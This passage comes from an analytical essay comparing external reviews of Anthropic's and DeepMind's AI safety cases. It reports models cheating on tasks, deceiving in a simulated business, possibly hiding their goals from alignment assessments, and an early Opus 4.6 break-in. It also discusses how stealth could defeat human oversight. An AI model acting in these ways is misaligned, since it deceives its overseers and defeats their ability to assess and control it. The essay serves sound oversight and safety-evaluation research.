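4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes it very hard for it to do serious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with three of the claims but was "uncertain" whether the model was unable to hide its goals. That doubt affects more than a quarter of the argument, because a clean result from the assessment is weak evidence about the model's goals if the model can fool it. METR also found that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight pathways to harm relied on the assessment, so one failure would weaken all three.

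METR's doubts came partly from its own tests. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Other researchers had seen the model behave deceptively in a simulated vending business. None of this behaviour was severe, but the alignment assessment had missed some of it, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other things too. A reviewer who only read the report closely would have had less reason to doubt the assessment.

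METR also pointed out that the new report left out an assumption stated in the 2025 pilot report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one does, possibly with poorer safeguards, Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other AI companies is much weaker. METR could find this omission by comparing the two reports, which is much easier than imagining a threat that nobody has described.

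The same comparison also shows that the pilot report covered nine pathways to harm and the Opus 4.6 report covers eight, leaving out the possibility that a model leaks information to sabotage its developer. METR raised no issue about this change in its March review, and agreed that a low risk from each of the eight pathways would mean a low risk overall. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the pathway, or may have treated it as part of another one, but a reviewer would want to ask why it is missing.

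Some of the written questions saved METR from pursuing doubts that Anthropic could easily settle. For example, METR was concerned that Anthropic's training tasks might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for this, and its private replies were enough for METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had briefly checked those by hand and found that they did not look worse than the rest.

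Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR a little less worried about that ability, but a little more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the report's other experiments. ONR's nuclear inspectors likewise treat a fault in a sample as a sign that there may be others outside it.

### Conclusions that needed outside evidence

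Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared the report with another Anthropic document and noticed that five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Three had thought it likely and two already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

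A staff survey was also central to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its review of that section, published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier research by METR had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

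METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". In the four-component example, this would be a failure of S, the assumption that the developer recorded the results correctly. Correcting the mistake would have made little difference, because the survey was weak evidence even when recorded correctly.

A more important fault was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR's high-access review later in the year was largely about this kind of speed-up.

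METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR still considered the conclusion inadequately supported in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR advises readers to use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

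Public use had also influenced the March review, in which METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. This kind of evidence is stronger when public use would be likely to reveal the problem. For example, if there is a 5% chance that a model can automate research, and an 80% chance that the public would hear about it within weeks if so, hearing nothing lowers the 5% to about 1%. If there is a 5% chance that the model has hidden dangerous goals, but only a 10% chance that weeks of use would reveal them, hearing nothing lowers the 5% only to about 4.5%. METR's reliance on public experience was therefore better justified in May, when the question was mainly about ability.

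A board deciding whether to release a model has no record of public use to consult. If reviewers need weeks of public use before they can accept a conclusion, their acceptance doesn't show that the safety case alone would have justified the release.

### Four person-months on a published argument

The team that reviewed DeepMind's case had far less contact with the developer than METR did. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents, using the Assurance 2.0 method. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the method, so their favourable view of it is not independent.

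DeepMind's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the setting it is in;
- tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

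The model only has to lack one of the two abilities, so the claim about the tests holds if either result is right. If the tests correctly show a lack of stealth with probability 0.90, and independently show a lack of situational awareness with probability 0.90, at least one result is right with probability 0.99. But the argument also depends on the claim that severe harm requires both abilities, which has no second line of support. If that claim has a probability of only 0.70, the whole argument holds with probability 0.69, and better tests could never raise this above 0.70.

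*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers tested the claim about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees and no worked examples. ONR's inspectors would call this kind of check a deep thin slice, because the reviewers followed one claim down to its basis.

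They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great damage:

- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

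Neither incident involved any stealth. What mattered was that someone had access to a critical system and the usual controls failed.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is weaker than the reviewers suggest. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, and a saboteur might have to disguise a change that an honest employee would submit openly, so the examples don't show that a misaligned model would need no stealth. They are still enough to put the burden of proof back on DeepMind, because they show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change.

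*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also develops three counter-cases:

- **The tests.** DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the same tools and memory as the one in use.
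- **Human oversight.** DeepMind had not described in practical terms how staff would oversee the model. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing them may also get tired or trust the software too much.
- **The way DeepMind develops models.** Tests of a finished product are never enough by themselves in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices. The reviewers wanted evidence about DeepMind's development process and organisation as well.

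The third counter-case would apply to almost any current AI safety case, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose between components. The first two are more specific, and the one on oversight challenges the same comparison with human employees that the CrowdStrike example does.

The reviewers found reasons to reject the case very early in their review. DeepMind had not published a full analysis of how the model could cause harm or made clear what system the case covered. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not send the case back at that point because they were not in close contact with DeepMind, so they spent part of their three months building some of the missing analysis themselves.

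Most of that extra work would have had little value for a reviewer whose only job is to advise on a release, because it could no longer change the decision. It was more useful to DeepMind and to other reviewers, who now have specific objections to answer.

The case may have been only a research exercise that DeepMind never used to make a decision. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision and found important gaps. They did not calculate their confidence in the top claim or conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

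### How the August 2026 report divides its pages

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more explicitly organised than the pilot report. Its eight main claims separate pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The table gives each claim's approximate length, based on the starting pages in Anthropic's table of contents.

| Claim | Starts on page | Pages |
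|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | 27 | 9 |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | 36 | 3 |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | 39 | 12 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | 51 | 2 |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | 53 | 10 |
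| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | 63 | Under 1 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | 63 | 2 |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | 65 | Under 1 |

Claims 1, 3 and 5 take up about 31 of the 38 pages. The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient takes up about two, although it has the same role as T, the most valuable component to check in the four-component example. A reviewer who split 20 days in proportion to page count would spend about one day on the threat modelling.

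The low page count doesn't prove that Anthropic neglected the subject. The section describes the threats in another two pages near the beginning and returns to the individual pathways after the eight claims. A claim of completeness is also hard to support at length, because there are no test results to report. But none of the four headings in the section's list of limitations (covert capabilities, sudden changes with scale, evaluation awareness and context-dependent misalignment) concerns a missing pathway. A reviewer could usefully spend the first day writing an independent list of pathways.

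### What access added

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under very different conditions. The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the misalignment section and was, in their words, "relatively lightweight". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the result in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), saying that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

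The November review covered the section on automated research and was part of a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, or a little over six person-months. They interviewed staff about fifteen times. The data METR saw included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

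In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, read the team's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

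METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a rate 1.9 times as fast. When METR included other developers' models, the rate was 1.4 times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could explain the trend as a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but the internal models don't fit that explanation. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the access changed the reviewers' minds, which reading the text alone might not have done.

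The two reviews are still a poor test of the effect of access, because they covered different subjects and the November team also had much more time. METR's May and November reviews are a closer comparison, because both covered automated research. In May, METR found the evidence inadequate and relied on what people outside Anthropic had seen. In November, it could study the rate of progress directly. But the models had changed too, so some of the difference may be due to faster progress rather than better access.

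Outsiders can check less of the November review. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement about the evidence it could not discuss.

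Anthropic also kept some control over what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. ONR's rule that the inspector should choose the samples exists to prevent this. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

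Giving a reviewer access can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's staff found the fourth cybersecurity incident and the training pressure on Opus 4 while preparing material for METR.

### The reviews compared

The table lists the component that seems to have mattered most in each review. The choice is partly a judgement, since the reviewers did not rank the components.

| Review | Effort and access | Component that mattered most | How reviewers found the problem | Did the conclusion change? |
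|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Ten weeks, a small team, internal documents | The assumption that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning | A checklist and a follow-up question | No, but METR became slightly less confident |
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Three weeks, more than two dozen questions | The claim that the model could not hide its goals | METR's own tests and outside experiments | No, but METR was uncertain about this claim |
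| External team on DeepMind's case, April 2026 | Four person-months, mostly public documents | The claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth | Tracing the evidence and looking for counterexamples | The team found important gaps; no change by DeepMind is known |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | The report and some non-public material | The step from a staff survey to a low risk | Examining the survey's design and results | No, but only because of outside evidence |
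| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | A light review of the text alone | The report's methodology | Reading the report | No |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Over six person-months, extensive internal data | Whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | The low risk rating stayed; METR thought the threshold might have been crossed |

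METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating all five times. The ratings may have been right, since METR had independent evidence for some of them. But when a reviewer always agrees with the main conclusion, readers learn little about what would make it disagree. METR's objections to individual claims are more informative because they differed from one review to the next.

Reviews that took more hours didn't consistently find more. In 2025, one follow-up question led to the correction of an important assumption, while the team reviewing DeepMind's case spent months on an argument it could have sent back early. The November investigation is the best example of a finding that needed a lot of time and access, because nobody could have estimated Anthropic's internal rate of progress by reading its report.

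These reviews don't show which method works best, because nobody gave the same safety case to two teams with equal time and different methods, or planted known faults to see which ones reviewers would find. Five of the six reviews also come from one organisation studying one company. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March and October 2026 reviews but did not use it. Any reviews that developers have vetoed would be missing from this comparison.

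Outside reviews missed at least one known incident, the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened a few weeks before METR began reviewing that model, but METR's March review doesn't mention it. METR could not have learned of it by asking Anthropic, which did not yet know about it. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.
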